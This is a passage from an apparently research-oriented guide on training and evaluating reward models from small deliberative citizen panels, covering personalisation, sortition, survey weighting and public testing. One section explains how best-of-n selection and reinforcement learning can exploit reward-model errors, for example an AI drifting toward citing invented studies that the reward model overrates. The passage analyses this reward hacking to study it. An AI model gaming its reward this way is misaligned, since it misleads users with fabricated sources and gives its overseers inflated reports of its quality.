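*LoRe*, developed at about the same time, uses nearly the same design. A person's score is again a weighted sum of shared scores, but the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so everyone's preferences are a blend of the same few basic reward functions. *LoRe* compares this design with a case-only model and two other personal methods, variational preference learning (VPL) and pluralistic alignment (PAL). VPL compresses a person's past judgements into a code that the reward model takes as input. PAL represents each person by an ideal point, which is a mixture of several prototypes that all users share, and predicts preferences from how close each response comes to that point.

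PersonalLLM had 1,000 known and 1,000 unseen simulated people, with nine adaptation examples for each unseen one. The Reddit data came from 40 real workers who had compared summaries of posts, 20 known and 20 unseen, with 50 adaptation examples each. The sample from PRISM, a chat dataset, had 643 known and 643 unseen people, with an average of fewer than four examples per person. The table gives accuracy on new pairs of responses, first for known evaluators and then for unseen ones.

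| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied preferences | Reddit summaries, 100 judgements per known evaluator | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-only | 86.3% / 86.4% | 60.0% / 60.0% | 64.0% / 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.4% / 86.5% | 63.6% / 62.1% | 64.6% / 58.2% |
| PAL | 85.0% / 86.5% | 64.1% / 64.9% | 70.8% / 59.0% |
| LoRe | 94.3% / 93.3% | 65.0% / 66.2% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

The high scores on PersonalLLM are partly due to how the researchers built the pairs. For each simulated person, they paired the highest-scoring of eight responses with the lowest-scoring. Such pairs are much easier to predict than two responses of similar quality. Personalisation mattered less as the simulated people became more alike. With unseen evaluators, LoRe's lead over the case-only model fell from 6.9 points when preferences varied most to 3.0 when they varied least.

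Results on PRISM show that a score for known evaluators can mislead. PAL scored 6.8 points higher than the case-only model on evaluators seen in training, but two points lower on unseen evaluators. The plain average of PAL's two scores, 64.9%, would hide that second result because it is above the case-only model's 62.5%. The researchers ran PAL and VPL themselves, so the methods' developers might have obtained better results.

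On PRISM, LoRe beat the case-only model by ten points with unseen evaluators, after fewer than four judgements from each. With that few, the reward-feature model did worse than the case-only model it was compared with. LoRe's restriction on the weights may explain some of this difference, because it stops a handful of judgements from pushing a person's predicted preferences to an extreme. LoRe may also have learned which language model's style each person liked, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on differences in style between language models. A test on responses from a single language model would help show whether it did.

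The Reddit experiment is the closest to a panel in size. It had 2,000 training judgements, 100 from each of the 20 known evaluators, compared with 2,400 in the invented panel. With unseen evaluators, LoRe scored 66.2% and the case-only model 60.0%. With 150 judgements per person, LoRe rose only to 66.7% while the case-only model rose to 64.3%, which cut LoRe's lead from 6.2 points to 2.4. Collecting more judgements and ignoring who made them could therefore provide much of the apparent benefit of personalisation. The smaller lead is fairly modest, given that scores varied by about a point between random divisions of the data.

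### Applying these results to a panel

None of the evaluators in these experiments deliberated before judging. If a panel largely agrees after its discussion, a personal model has less to learn. For example, when the invented panel split nine to three on 80 cases and agreed on the rest, a case-only model could score at most 90%, so knowing who was judging could add at most ten points. To gain all ten, a personal model would have to predict which three people dissented on each divided case.

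Panellists have also deliberated and outsiders have not, a difference that adaptation examples may not capture. Suppose a newcomer prefers the neutral response in several cases about families. The model can learn that preference and predict the newcomer's next judgement, but those examples don't show whether hearing Ana's story about her father would have changed the newcomer's mind. To predict people's judgements after deliberation, developers need adaptation and test judgements from people who have deliberated in a separate group.

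A small panel also supplies few examples of how people differ. Barreto and colleagues trained on between 20 and 100 simulated evaluators and found that accuracy on new evaluators rose with the number used in training. They used 32 learned features in many of their tests, and warn that a model with too many features can turn into a separate reward model for each evaluator it was trained on. With one table held out, the invented panel has only eight evaluators left for training, so 32 features would be four per person. Even two or three features may be hard to learn reliably from eight people.

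By rotating the tables and case sets, the developers can subtract each panellist's doubly held-out score from their case-held-out score to measure the gap between known and unseen evaluators. The estimate will be rough. If the average gaps at the three tables were 2, 4 and 6 points, their mean would be 4 points, but the 95% interval would run from −1 to 9. A true gap of 2.8 points, as in the InstructGPT experiment, would be hard to distinguish from no gap.

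For a panel of this size, a case-only reward model is the sensible starting point. The developers can also train a personal model for comparison, with at most two or three features. They should use the personal model for known panellists only if it beats the case-only model on new cases. They should use it for newcomers only if it also beats the case-only model on a held-out table, with as many adaptation examples as newcomers would be willing to supply. Demographic details are useful for checking who is on the panel, but these experiments give little reason to substitute them for a newcomer's own judgements.

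## Extending a claim from the panel to a population

When developers hold out one table of the invented panel, a good score on that table is evidence that the model would predict the judgements of other people the organisers recruited and prepared the same way. It is weak evidence that the model would predict the judgements of a town's or country's residents, most of whom never received the invitation or read the briefing.

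Testing a model on held-out panellists cannot reveal the influence of a briefing that every panellist read, or of a facilitator who steered every table the same way. Suppose the briefing covers research in which families did better after talking openly about a parent's drinking, and panellists at every table come to prefer direct advice. A model trained on any two tables might then predict 85% of the third table's judgements. If residents who haven't read the briefing are more cautious, the model might predict only 70% of theirs.

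A panel can become different from a population at five stages:

| Stage | How the panel can become different | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | A mailing list misses everyone who isn't on it | Invite people from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses |
| Acceptance | People with free time or an interest in AI are more likely to accept | Pay panellists, cover childcare and record who declined |
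| Briefing | Panellists learn facts that most people don't know | Keep the briefing, and give it to some of the people in a later test |
| Discussion | One panellist's story can change a whole table's judgements | Run separate tables, and convene new ones for the test |
| Cases | The 200 prompts may differ from those the AI will receive | Draw the test prompts at random from real ones |

Large exercises have the same gaps. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries agreed, on average, with a reasoning model's interpretation of the Model Spec about 80% of the time. All of them could read English, and OpenAI had picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, so agreement could be higher or lower among the general public on everyday prompts.

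### Quotas and selection by lot

A quota fixes how many panellists must come from a particular group. Selection by lot, also called sortition, chooses individuals at random. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often combine the two. They invite many people, then randomly draw a panel that meets the quotas from those who accept.

Suppose 60% of a town's adults have no university degree, but only 100 of the 1,200 volunteers are in that group. The organisers reserve seven of the panel's twelve seats for people without a degree. Each of the 100 then has a 7% chance of a seat, while each of the 1,100 graduates has a chance of 5/1,100, or about 0.45%.

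With several quotas, organisers can choose between many lotteries. Sana and colleagues use a procedure called LEXIMIN, which makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It gives equal chances to any two volunteers who match on every characteristic that has a quota. This prevents organisers from favouring volunteers they know, but people who didn't volunteer still have no chance of being selected.

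Organisers normally set quotas for one characteristic at a time. A panel of twelve could therefore meet quotas of six women, six men, six younger people and six older people while consisting entirely of younger women and older men. Small panels also cannot meet many quotas at once. Sana and colleagues allowed each group's share of the panel to be up to a tenth above or below its share of the population. For a group that makes up 15% of the population, a panel of 145 could include between 20 and 23 members. A panel of twelve would need between 1.62 and 1.98, a range that contains no whole number.

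### Weighting an unbalanced panel

Organisers who end up with an unbalanced panel can correct some of the imbalance by giving people from scarce groups more weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the panel

Suppose the organisers of the invented panel set no quotas and recruited nine graduates and three people without a degree from the same town. On new cases, the model predicts the graduates' judgements better than those of the other three.

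| Group | Share of the town | Share of the panel | Weight | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 75% | 0.53 | 80% |
| No degree | 60% | 25% | 2.4 | 60% |

The plain average over the twelve panellists is 75%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60% = 68%. This is a better estimate for the town, as long as the panellists in each group are typical of that group.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on three people. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with a formula in which w is each person's weight:

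equivalent number of people = (Σw)² / Σw² = 12² / (9 × 0.53² + 3 × 2.4²) ≈ 7.3

If people at the same table also resemble one another, as in the earlier example with a design effect of 1.9, the twelve panellists provide only about as much information as 3.8 independent people (7.3/1.9).

Developers can use the same weights in training by multiplying each panellist's loss by that person's weight. Suppose the nine graduates prefer the neutral response to the question about a parent's drinking, and the other three prefer the direct one. Weighting raises support for the direct response from 25% to 60%, so the reward model would learn to score that response higher because of three people's judgements.

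### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the panel. If nobody over 70 took part, the formula would divide by zero. Suppose people over 70 make up 15% of the town, and the model is 70% accurate for everyone else. Its accuracy for the whole town could be anywhere from 59.5% (0.85 × 70%), if it got every older person's judgement wrong, to 74.5%, if it got them all right. Both extremes are unlikely, but the panel's data cannot narrow the range.

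Weighting also assumes that the people who joined the panel are like the rest of their demographic group. Suppose only a fifth of residents without a degree would accept an invitation to discuss AI, and the model is 60% accurate for them but 45% accurate for the other four-fifths. Its accuracy for the whole group is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 45% = 48%, and its accuracy for the town is about 61%. The weighted estimate would still be 68%, because the panel includes only people who would accept.

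This second problem is probably common. In the earlier experiments, demographic details added almost nothing to predictions for unseen evaluators, so a panel can match a population's age, gender and education without matching its judgements. For the same reason, some demographic imbalances may do little harm. Organisers should worry more about characteristics that affect both who joins and how they judge, such as trust in AI or experience of the subject. They can ask panellists about these before the discussion and compare the answers with a survey of the public, if one exists.

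Weights can also give one person too much influence. If the panel had eleven graduates and only one person without a degree, that person would have a weight of 7.2 and account for 60% of the weighted average. By the formula for the equivalent number of people, the twelve panellists would be equivalent to about 2.7 people. Developers can cap the weights, but this moves the average back towards the unbalanced panel's unweighted average.

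Nor can weights undo the briefing or the discussion. They change how much each panellist counts, but every panellist has still heard the evidence.

### Testing on a fresh probability sample

The direct way to find out whether a model predicts a population's judgements is to ask members of that population who had nothing to do with the panel. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and nobody's chance is zero. The chances need not be equal, because researchers can weight each person by one divided by their chance of selection. A test for the invented panel's model could work as follows:

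1. Finish the model and stop changing it. Save a copy so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.
2. Define the population, for example all adults in the town, and draw people at random from a list that covers it. Leave out the panellists and anyone whose judgements helped developers choose the training settings.
3. Use new cases, with prompts drawn at random from those the AI receives. Give each person a different selection.
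4. Decide whether people will judge with or without deliberation. To test both, assign half of the sample at random to new discussion tables and let the other half judge straight away.
5. Preregister the comparison, which means publishing it with a date before collecting any judgements. State the score, the rival model, the subgroups and the smallest difference that would matter.
6. Report the results for each subgroup, with the number of people in it and an interval. Also report how many of the people selected took part.

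A panel-trained model could predict the public's judgements fairly well without having learned anything useful from the panel, so it matters how it compares with a rival model. An existing reward model trained on ordinary preference data would be a suitable rival. If the panel-trained model predicts the public no better, the developers cannot claim that the panel improved predictions for this population.

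With the variances from the earlier example, 400 people judging 20 different cases each would give an interval of about 1.3 percentage points either side of the average accuracy. A subgroup making up 15% of the sample would have 60 people and an interval of about 3.5 points either side. These figures apply to people who judge alone, and the interval would be wider for the half that deliberates because its members influence one another.

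Some people selected at random may not take part. Suppose 30% do, and the model is 70% accurate for them but would be 60% accurate for the rest. Its accuracy for the whole population would then be 63%. A probability sample still has an advantage over a call for volunteers, because researchers know whom they selected. They can approach some of the non-responders again, perhaps with a higher payment, and check whether the model is less accurate for them.

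### Training on a panel chosen by lot

Sana and colleagues tried quotas and weighting in the training itself. Their data came from PRISM, the chat dataset described earlier, whose participants live in many countries. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and the largest panel that could match the United States on all seven had 145 people.

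They compared two ways of using the lottery. In the first, called Hard Panel, they drew one panel S and trained only on its k = 145 members:

Hard Panel loss = (1/k) Σ_(i in S) L_i

L_i is the average loss on person i's comparisons, so each member counts equally. In the second, called Soft Panel, they kept everyone and weighted each person by π_i, that person's chance of being drawn:

Soft Panel loss = (1/k) Σ_(all i) π_i L_i

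Soft Panel multiplies by each person's chance of selection to imitate a lottery without discarding anyone. Ordinary survey weights divide by that chance instead, because they are meant to undo the effect of a lottery that has already taken place. In the example of the 1,200 volunteers, a person without a degree would count about 15 times as much as a graduate. The researchers prove that, for any model, the Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might produce.

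They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, in both ways. For comparison, they also trained it on all of PRISM without weights and on data from a subset of 230 people whom PRISM's makers had chosen to represent the United States, and they kept an untrained copy. All five models then answered 3,000 questions, 40 for each of the 75 clauses in the constitution that the public helped write in the study by Huang and colleagues. Another language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the questions and ranked the five answers to each, repeating the ranking five times with the answers in a different order. A model scored four points for each first place and none for each last place.

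| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison in training | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

GPT-5.2 ranked the Hard Panel model above the all-PRISM model 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model above the all-PRISM model 52.0% of the time. Two smaller Llama models gave the same order. Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic balance in training moves a model towards the values of a representative public.

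Comparing Hard Panel with Soft Panel casts doubt on that explanation. Both methods give each demographic group about the same influence on average, and Soft Panel has ten times as much data. If demographic balance produced Hard Panel's lead, Soft Panel should have gained about as much, but it gained 0.08 points over the all-PRISM model while Hard Panel gained 0.53. The researchers suggest that Hard Panel beat the US subset because LEXIMIN protects members of scarce groups and treats similar people equally, but Soft Panel uses the same lottery and so has these properties too.

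Repetition in training is another possible explanation for the scores. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so comparisons in the smaller datasets were repeated more often, and the scores follow the same order as the number of repeats. To check for a related problem, they retrained the Hard Panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same, but each comparison in the Hard Panel data was still repeated about 12 times. None of the five models was trained on 145 people drawn from PRISM without quotas. Such a model would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of a small, often repeated dataset.

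Even Soft Panel's small gain may come partly from equalising people's influence, whatever their demographics. Soft Panel gives each person's comparisons the same total influence before it applies the lottery weights, while training on all of PRISM gives more influence to people who supplied more comparisons.

### What the 75-clause yardstick measures

Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge how well each model's answers followed rules that a separate group of Americans supported. They did not test the models on the judgements of held-out people. When GPT-5.2 repeated its rankings, it put about 89% of pairs of answers in the same order, so it judged consistently, but this does not show that Americans would agree with it.

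The constitution is also poorly suited to telling one public from another. Its clauses had broad support, and they favour responses that are friendly, easy to understand and unbiased, which people in many countries would probably like. A model could therefore score well because its answers are clearer, without having learned anything specific to the United States.

The panel's make-up also suggests that the score does not mainly measure closeness to American opinion. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's US sample. Another 27 came from the United Kingdom, and the rest mainly from other countries. Although the panel matched the US population's margins, it was mostly foreign and so was not a sample of Americans. Yet the model trained on this panel followed the American rules better than the one trained on the US subset.

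The researchers drew a single panel, whose members did not deliberate. They calculated the intervals around the average points by resampling GPT-5.2's 15,000 rankings and kept the panel fixed. The intervals are narrow, about 0.02 points either side for Hard Panel, because they exclude the largest uncertainty, which is how the result would change with a different 145 people. A stronger experiment would draw 20 panels with quotas and 20 without, train a model on each and compare the two sets of scores. Testing all the models on comparisons made by American PRISM participants who were left out of every panel would show whether quotas help to predict Americans' judgements.

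A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second dataset and reaches a more cautious conclusion. Hard Panel again did best on PRISM, but Soft Panel was more competitive when choosing a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. The benefit of selection by lot is "dataset-dependent", so a panel organiser cannot assume it will appear elsewhere.

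### Written rules from 1,002 Americans

The constitution Sana and colleagues used as their yardstick is itself a claim about a population. Huang and colleagues recruited their participants through a survey company to match the United States on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the company did not track. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because such people had produced poor data in earlier trials.

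Anthropic, the AI developer that worked on the study, calls the sample "roughly representative", which is fair. In March 2023, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues took this as reassurance that the screening would not bias the sample much, but 42% had not heard of it, and developers can learn little from the vote about what those people would want.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement s by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

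consensus(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% agreement in both groups. A statement with 100% agreement in one group and 70% in the other would just miss it.

The votes are good evidence that Americans of this kind agree on many general rules for AI. On the typical statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was about 75 percentage points. But the figures for the selected statements are probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same votes to select the statements and to measure their support. If participants spread their 38,252 votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139, so 85% support would have a standard error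 of about three percentage points. Some statements will have passed by luck, and a second sample would show how many. The participants also never approved the final text, because they voted before the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

To test the effect of these rules, the researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that the choice of constitution changed the model's behaviour, but not that the public prefers the result. Hired evaluators in the United States compared the two models' responses and found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they were not a sample of the public,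 and the 1,002 participants did not judge the responses.

How closely a model's answers resemble the public's is a poor measure of whether the public would approve of it. For example, the model with the public's constitution gave answers to opinion survey questions that were two to three points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its rules about impartiality. People may want an AI that doesn't take political sides, even their own.

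| Claim about the public | Support from the study |
|---|---|
| Americans who know of generative AI agree on many general rules for it | Good |
| They would approve the 75 clauses as written | Indirect, because they voted on earlier wording |
| They prefer the responses of the model trained on those clauses | None |
| They would support the same rules after deliberating | None, because they voted without discussion |

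### Studies that returned to the public

A second sample can test whether one group's output also suits other people. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, asked 100 people how far chatbots should adapt to the individual. A language model turned their answers into five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the population. The researchers then showed the statements to 100 new people, chosen to reflect the United States in sex, age and race, and matched 20 of them to each statement. Of these 100 people, 75% said their statement captured their view perfectly and 18% said it mostly did.

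The result held even though the new participants had seen only a short introduction, while the first 100 had worked through detailed scenarios and written out their opinions. But the researchers used the new participants' own ratings to match them with statements, so the test shows that most people liked at least one of the five. That is easier to achieve than predicting in advance which statement each person would like. Four of the five statements also made much the same points, about privacy and control over one's data.

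A later trial by Fish and colleagues, on abortion policy, shows why it helps to test a simpler method for comparison. Again, 100 people supplied the opinions and 100 new people rated the results, all recruited through Prolific. Eighty-four of the raters said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The researchers also asked a language model to write five statements directly from the same opinions, without their more elaborate method, and 78 raters gave these the same high ratings. Without that comparison, readers could easily have attributed the whole 84% to the elaborate method.

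OpenAI has run a similar test on written criteria for chatbot responses. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected prompt-specific criteria from about 1,000 people, then used them to score new responses to 140 of the prompts. They asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank the responses. When one response scored higher than another on the criteria, people in both groups preferred it a little over 60% of the time. The criteria therefore predicted the preferences of new people about as well as those of the people who had helped to write them.

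In the terms used for the invented panel, this was a person-held-out test with new responses. The prompts had to stay the same because Hitzig and colleagues collected separate criteria for each one. Their method cannot predict judgements about a prompt that has no criteria, whereas a panel's reward model can at least produce a prediction. The new people came from more countries than the original ones, which makes the test more demanding, but they were not a probability sample of any population.

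OpenAI did not take this step when it changed its Model Spec in 2025. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement with the participants' rankings, which is closer to training on those rankings than to testing on new ones. The company acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

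Some researchers instead ask people what would suit everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a survey in which 51 people compared two AI constitutions and said which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI across the US population. The second answer shows whether people would accept a rule that they would not choose for themselves. It cannot replace a sample of the population, because it is still only the opinion of the people surveyed.

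Developers already pay for surveys large enough to include a proper test. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI through the polling company YouGov, and weighted the answers to represent the country. YouGov relies mainly on people who have signed up to answer surveys, so this was not a strict probability sample, but it included people who do not use AI. If a random 1% of the respondents had each judged 20 new cases, about 520 people would have given 10,400 judgements, which is more than the test proposed for the invented panel requires.

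## Testing the trained AI's own responses

A test with hundreds of members of the public can show how well a reward model predicts their choices between existing responses. But the public will read new responses, which the AI writes after training has changed its behaviour, so developers have to test those too.

### How selection picks out the reward model's mistakes

Suppose the AI writes four responses to the question about a parent's drinking, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. To keep the example simple, the panel's real opinion and the reward model's scores use the same ten-point scale:

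| Response | Panel's opinion | Reward model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The reward model's errors average zero, and it orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. But the system keeps response B, whose score is two points too high, and discards response A, which the panel prefers. Even when a reward model's errors average zero, the response with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high.

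The overestimate grows with the number of responses. Suppose the quality of the responses and the reward model's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. This reward model would put 75% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order. If the average response has a quality of 0, keeping the highest-scoring response would give:

| Responses written | Average score of the chosen response | Its average quality |
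|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Selection improves the responses, but developers who reported the scores would claim twice the improvement that the panel would see.

Selecting the responses that the reward model scores highest can make them worse if some of its errors are rare but large. Suppose the panellists liked responses that cited research, and one in a hundred of the AI's responses cites an invented study. The panellists would reject these responses, but the reward model scores them above all others. The panel's 200 cases contain 400 responses, of which about four would have this flaw. Even if the reward model got all four cases wrong, its accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. But if the AI writes 16 responses to each prompt, about 15% of prompts will produce at least one response that cites an invented study,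 and the system will always select such a response. With 64 responses, the figure is 47%.

Reinforcement learning makes the AI more likely to write whatever scores well, so it could turn invented studies from a rare flaw into a common one. The AI's responses may also become longer, more formal or otherwise unlike the ones the panellists judged. The reward model's accuracy on the old responses is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. Developers can limit this drift with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that the original AI would have been unlikely to write.

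### Whether accuracy predicts better responses

In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better responses. They used reward-guided decoding, which steers a language model as it writes, without retraining it. To choose each next token (a word or part of a word), the system adds the reward model's score to the language model's own score for each likely candidate, and picks the one with the highest total.

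They first checked whether this combined scoring ranked stored responses correctly. Reward models that were more accurate on their own gave only slightly better results. Kendall's τ between the reward models' rankings on these two measures, which would be about 0 if the rankings were unrelated, was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM.

They then tested what the system wrote, using researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers had given their papers. The reward models learned to tell an author's own title from the title of a similar paper by someone else. The system wrote a title for each new abstract, and Rezk and colleagues measured how many words it shared with the author's title, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the results for the largest language model, with 7 billion parameters:

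| Method | Reward model's accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| PReF, a personal reward model | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Case-only reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| Case-only reward model that averages its scores over all tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt, no reward model | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the case-only model differed by almost 20 points in accuracy, but their titles were about equally good. The two case-only models were equally accurate, but one produced much worse titles than the other. Putting relevant examples in the prompt, without any reward model, worked best.

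The experiment also shows why developers shouldn't use a reward model to judge the AI it has guided. The case-only model's guidance improved 99.9% of the titles according to its own scores, but the average word-overlap score rose by only half a point.

DPO, which trains the AI directly on preferences, had a similar problem. The smallest language model, trained with a personalised version of DPO, ranked 77.6% of stored pairs correctly, but its titles had a word overlap of 40.7, compared with 40.3 for the untrained model.

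These results are stronger evidence against reward-guided decoding than against other uses of a reward model. The reward models were trained on complete titles but used to score unfinished ones, a problem that doesn't arise when a system chooses between finished responses. Several methods also scored within a tenth of a point of one another, so the guidance may have barely changed the titles. Word overlap is also a poor substitute for asking people, because a good title can share few words with the author's.

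Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's published code did not reproduce its reported lead over a case-only model. In their own test on PRISM, the case-only model was 77.9% accurate and LoRe was 66.0% accurate. This makes the ten-point lead reported for LoRe with unseen evaluators on PRISM much less certain.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested two methods that a panel's developers are more likely to use, selection from 16 responses and reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with two well-written responses. One response meets criteria specific to the person who asked, and the other deliberately avoids them. They used six existing reward models to guide a small language model, and a larger language model scored how well the results met each person's criteria. The table averages the results over three subject areas:

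| Reward model | Accuracy on stored pairs | Score after selection from 16 | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (the starting model) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

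Ma and colleagues report little evidence for their claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform in use. The most accurate reward model produced the best responses, but the least accurate one, which was barely better than guessing, came second with both selection and reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between accuracy and the final score was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, and about a quarter of random orderings of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37. For the two older benchmarks they tested, the correlations were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14.

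The difference between selection and reinforcement learning is clearer. Selection beat the starting model for all six reward models in all three subject areas. Reinforcement learning made the results worse in seven of those 18 combinations, and in one the score fell from 0.138 to 0.009. Ma and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero, so it did not limit how far the model could drift from the starting model. One would expect these results if training had exploited errors in the reward models, although unstable training could also produce them.

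A language model also did the final scoring. It agreed with human raters about which response was better in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy to judge. The human raters gave the better response about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the person's criteria and the worse one about 1.5. The language model may be much less reliable when two responses are closer in quality.

### People rating what the AI wrote

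Bakker and colleagues had people in groups of four or five write their opinions on a political question, then rate statements the AI had written. They used two seven-point scales, one for how much they agreed with a statement and one for its quality. Of the 3,211 participants, 1,524 supplied training data. The researchers recruited new people for every session, so those who rated the final AI had not helped to train it.

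The questions were also new. Software had sorted them into 110 topics, and about half of the held-out questions came from topics not in the training data. As in a doubly held-out test, the final ratings therefore came from new people on new questions, but they measured what people thought of the AI's own writing.

The main system fine-tuned a language model on statements that people had rated highly, then used a reward model to choose the best of 16 candidates. The researchers compared it with three simpler systems:

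| Baseline | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuned model, writing one statement | Whether selection by the reward model helps |
| The original model with three examples in its prompt | Whether fine-tuning and selection together beat examples |
| The original model without examples | Whether they beat a simple instruction |

Groups preferred the main system to the two untrained ones more than 70% of the time. Its lead over the fine-tuned model without selection was smaller but statistically significant. In the researchers' regression, selection by the reward model raised agreement by 0.12, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.40 compared with putting examples in the prompt. The gain from selection is direct evidence that the reward model was finding statements people liked, and not just statements it had overrated. The system's lead over all three baselines was about as large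 on new topics as on familiar ones.

Participants also rated the opinions written by other members of their group. A person's favourite AI statement beat their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time on familiar topics and 59.5% of the time on new ones. This is a fairly easy comparison for the AI, because the other members wrote to express their own views, not to win the group's agreement.

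People might have preferred the AI's statements because they were sensible and well written, whatever the group thought. To check this, the researchers secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the AI's input and then asked all five members to rate the resulting statement. The members whose opinions were left out agreed with it less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's statements therefore depended on the particular opinions it had received.

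That result also limits what the study shows about strangers. The AI did not have to predict what new people would think, because they had just told it in writing. It had learned to turn several opinions into a statement that the people who held them would accept, and this skill worked with new groups. An AI trained on the invented panel's judgements usually gets only a prompt. It has to apply what the panel valued without being told the opinions of the person asking, which is harder.

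### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed this work into a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. The system writes a group statement, collects the members' criticisms of it and then revises it.

In one experiment, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected ratings, but people still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers allowed for length. The mediators were not professionals, so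 the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform experienced ones.

People might also prefer a revised statement just because they had put effort into criticising the first one. In a separate experiment with 245 people, everyone wrote criticisms, but only some of the revised statements took them into account. Participants preferred the statements that did. As in the test with missing opinions, the researchers changed only one input.

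Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a new sample of 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, chose them to represent the UK in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They supported the AI's statements about as strongly as earlier participants had, and agreement within groups again rose. This is good evidence that the system works for a broader range of people than those who supplied its training data. But the assembly had no human mediators, so it did not repeat the 56% to 44% comparison in a representative sample.

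Two hundred people are also too few to say much about particular groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, notes that people over 65 were under-represented in the training data and calls for targeted tests across subgroups. The new participants also wrote down their opinions first, so this study too is weak evidence about an AI that has to respond to strangers without written opinions to work from.

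### A blind comparison for the invented panel

The developers of the invented panel's AI can test its responses as follows:

1. Freeze the AI and every setting that affects its responses. If the public version will choose the best of 16 responses, test it that way.
2. Choose a baseline. The same AI before training on the panel's judgements shows whether that training helped at all. A version trained on the panel's judgements from before the discussion shows what the discussion added. Rezk and colleagues' results suggest also trying the untrained AI with the panel's judgements of similar cases in its prompt.
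3. Draw new prompts at random from those the AI receives, and have the trained AI and the baseline respond to each. Keep every response, including the bad ones.
4. Show each evaluator a prompt and the two responses in random order, without revealing which system wrote which. Remove anything that would identify the system, such as a name.
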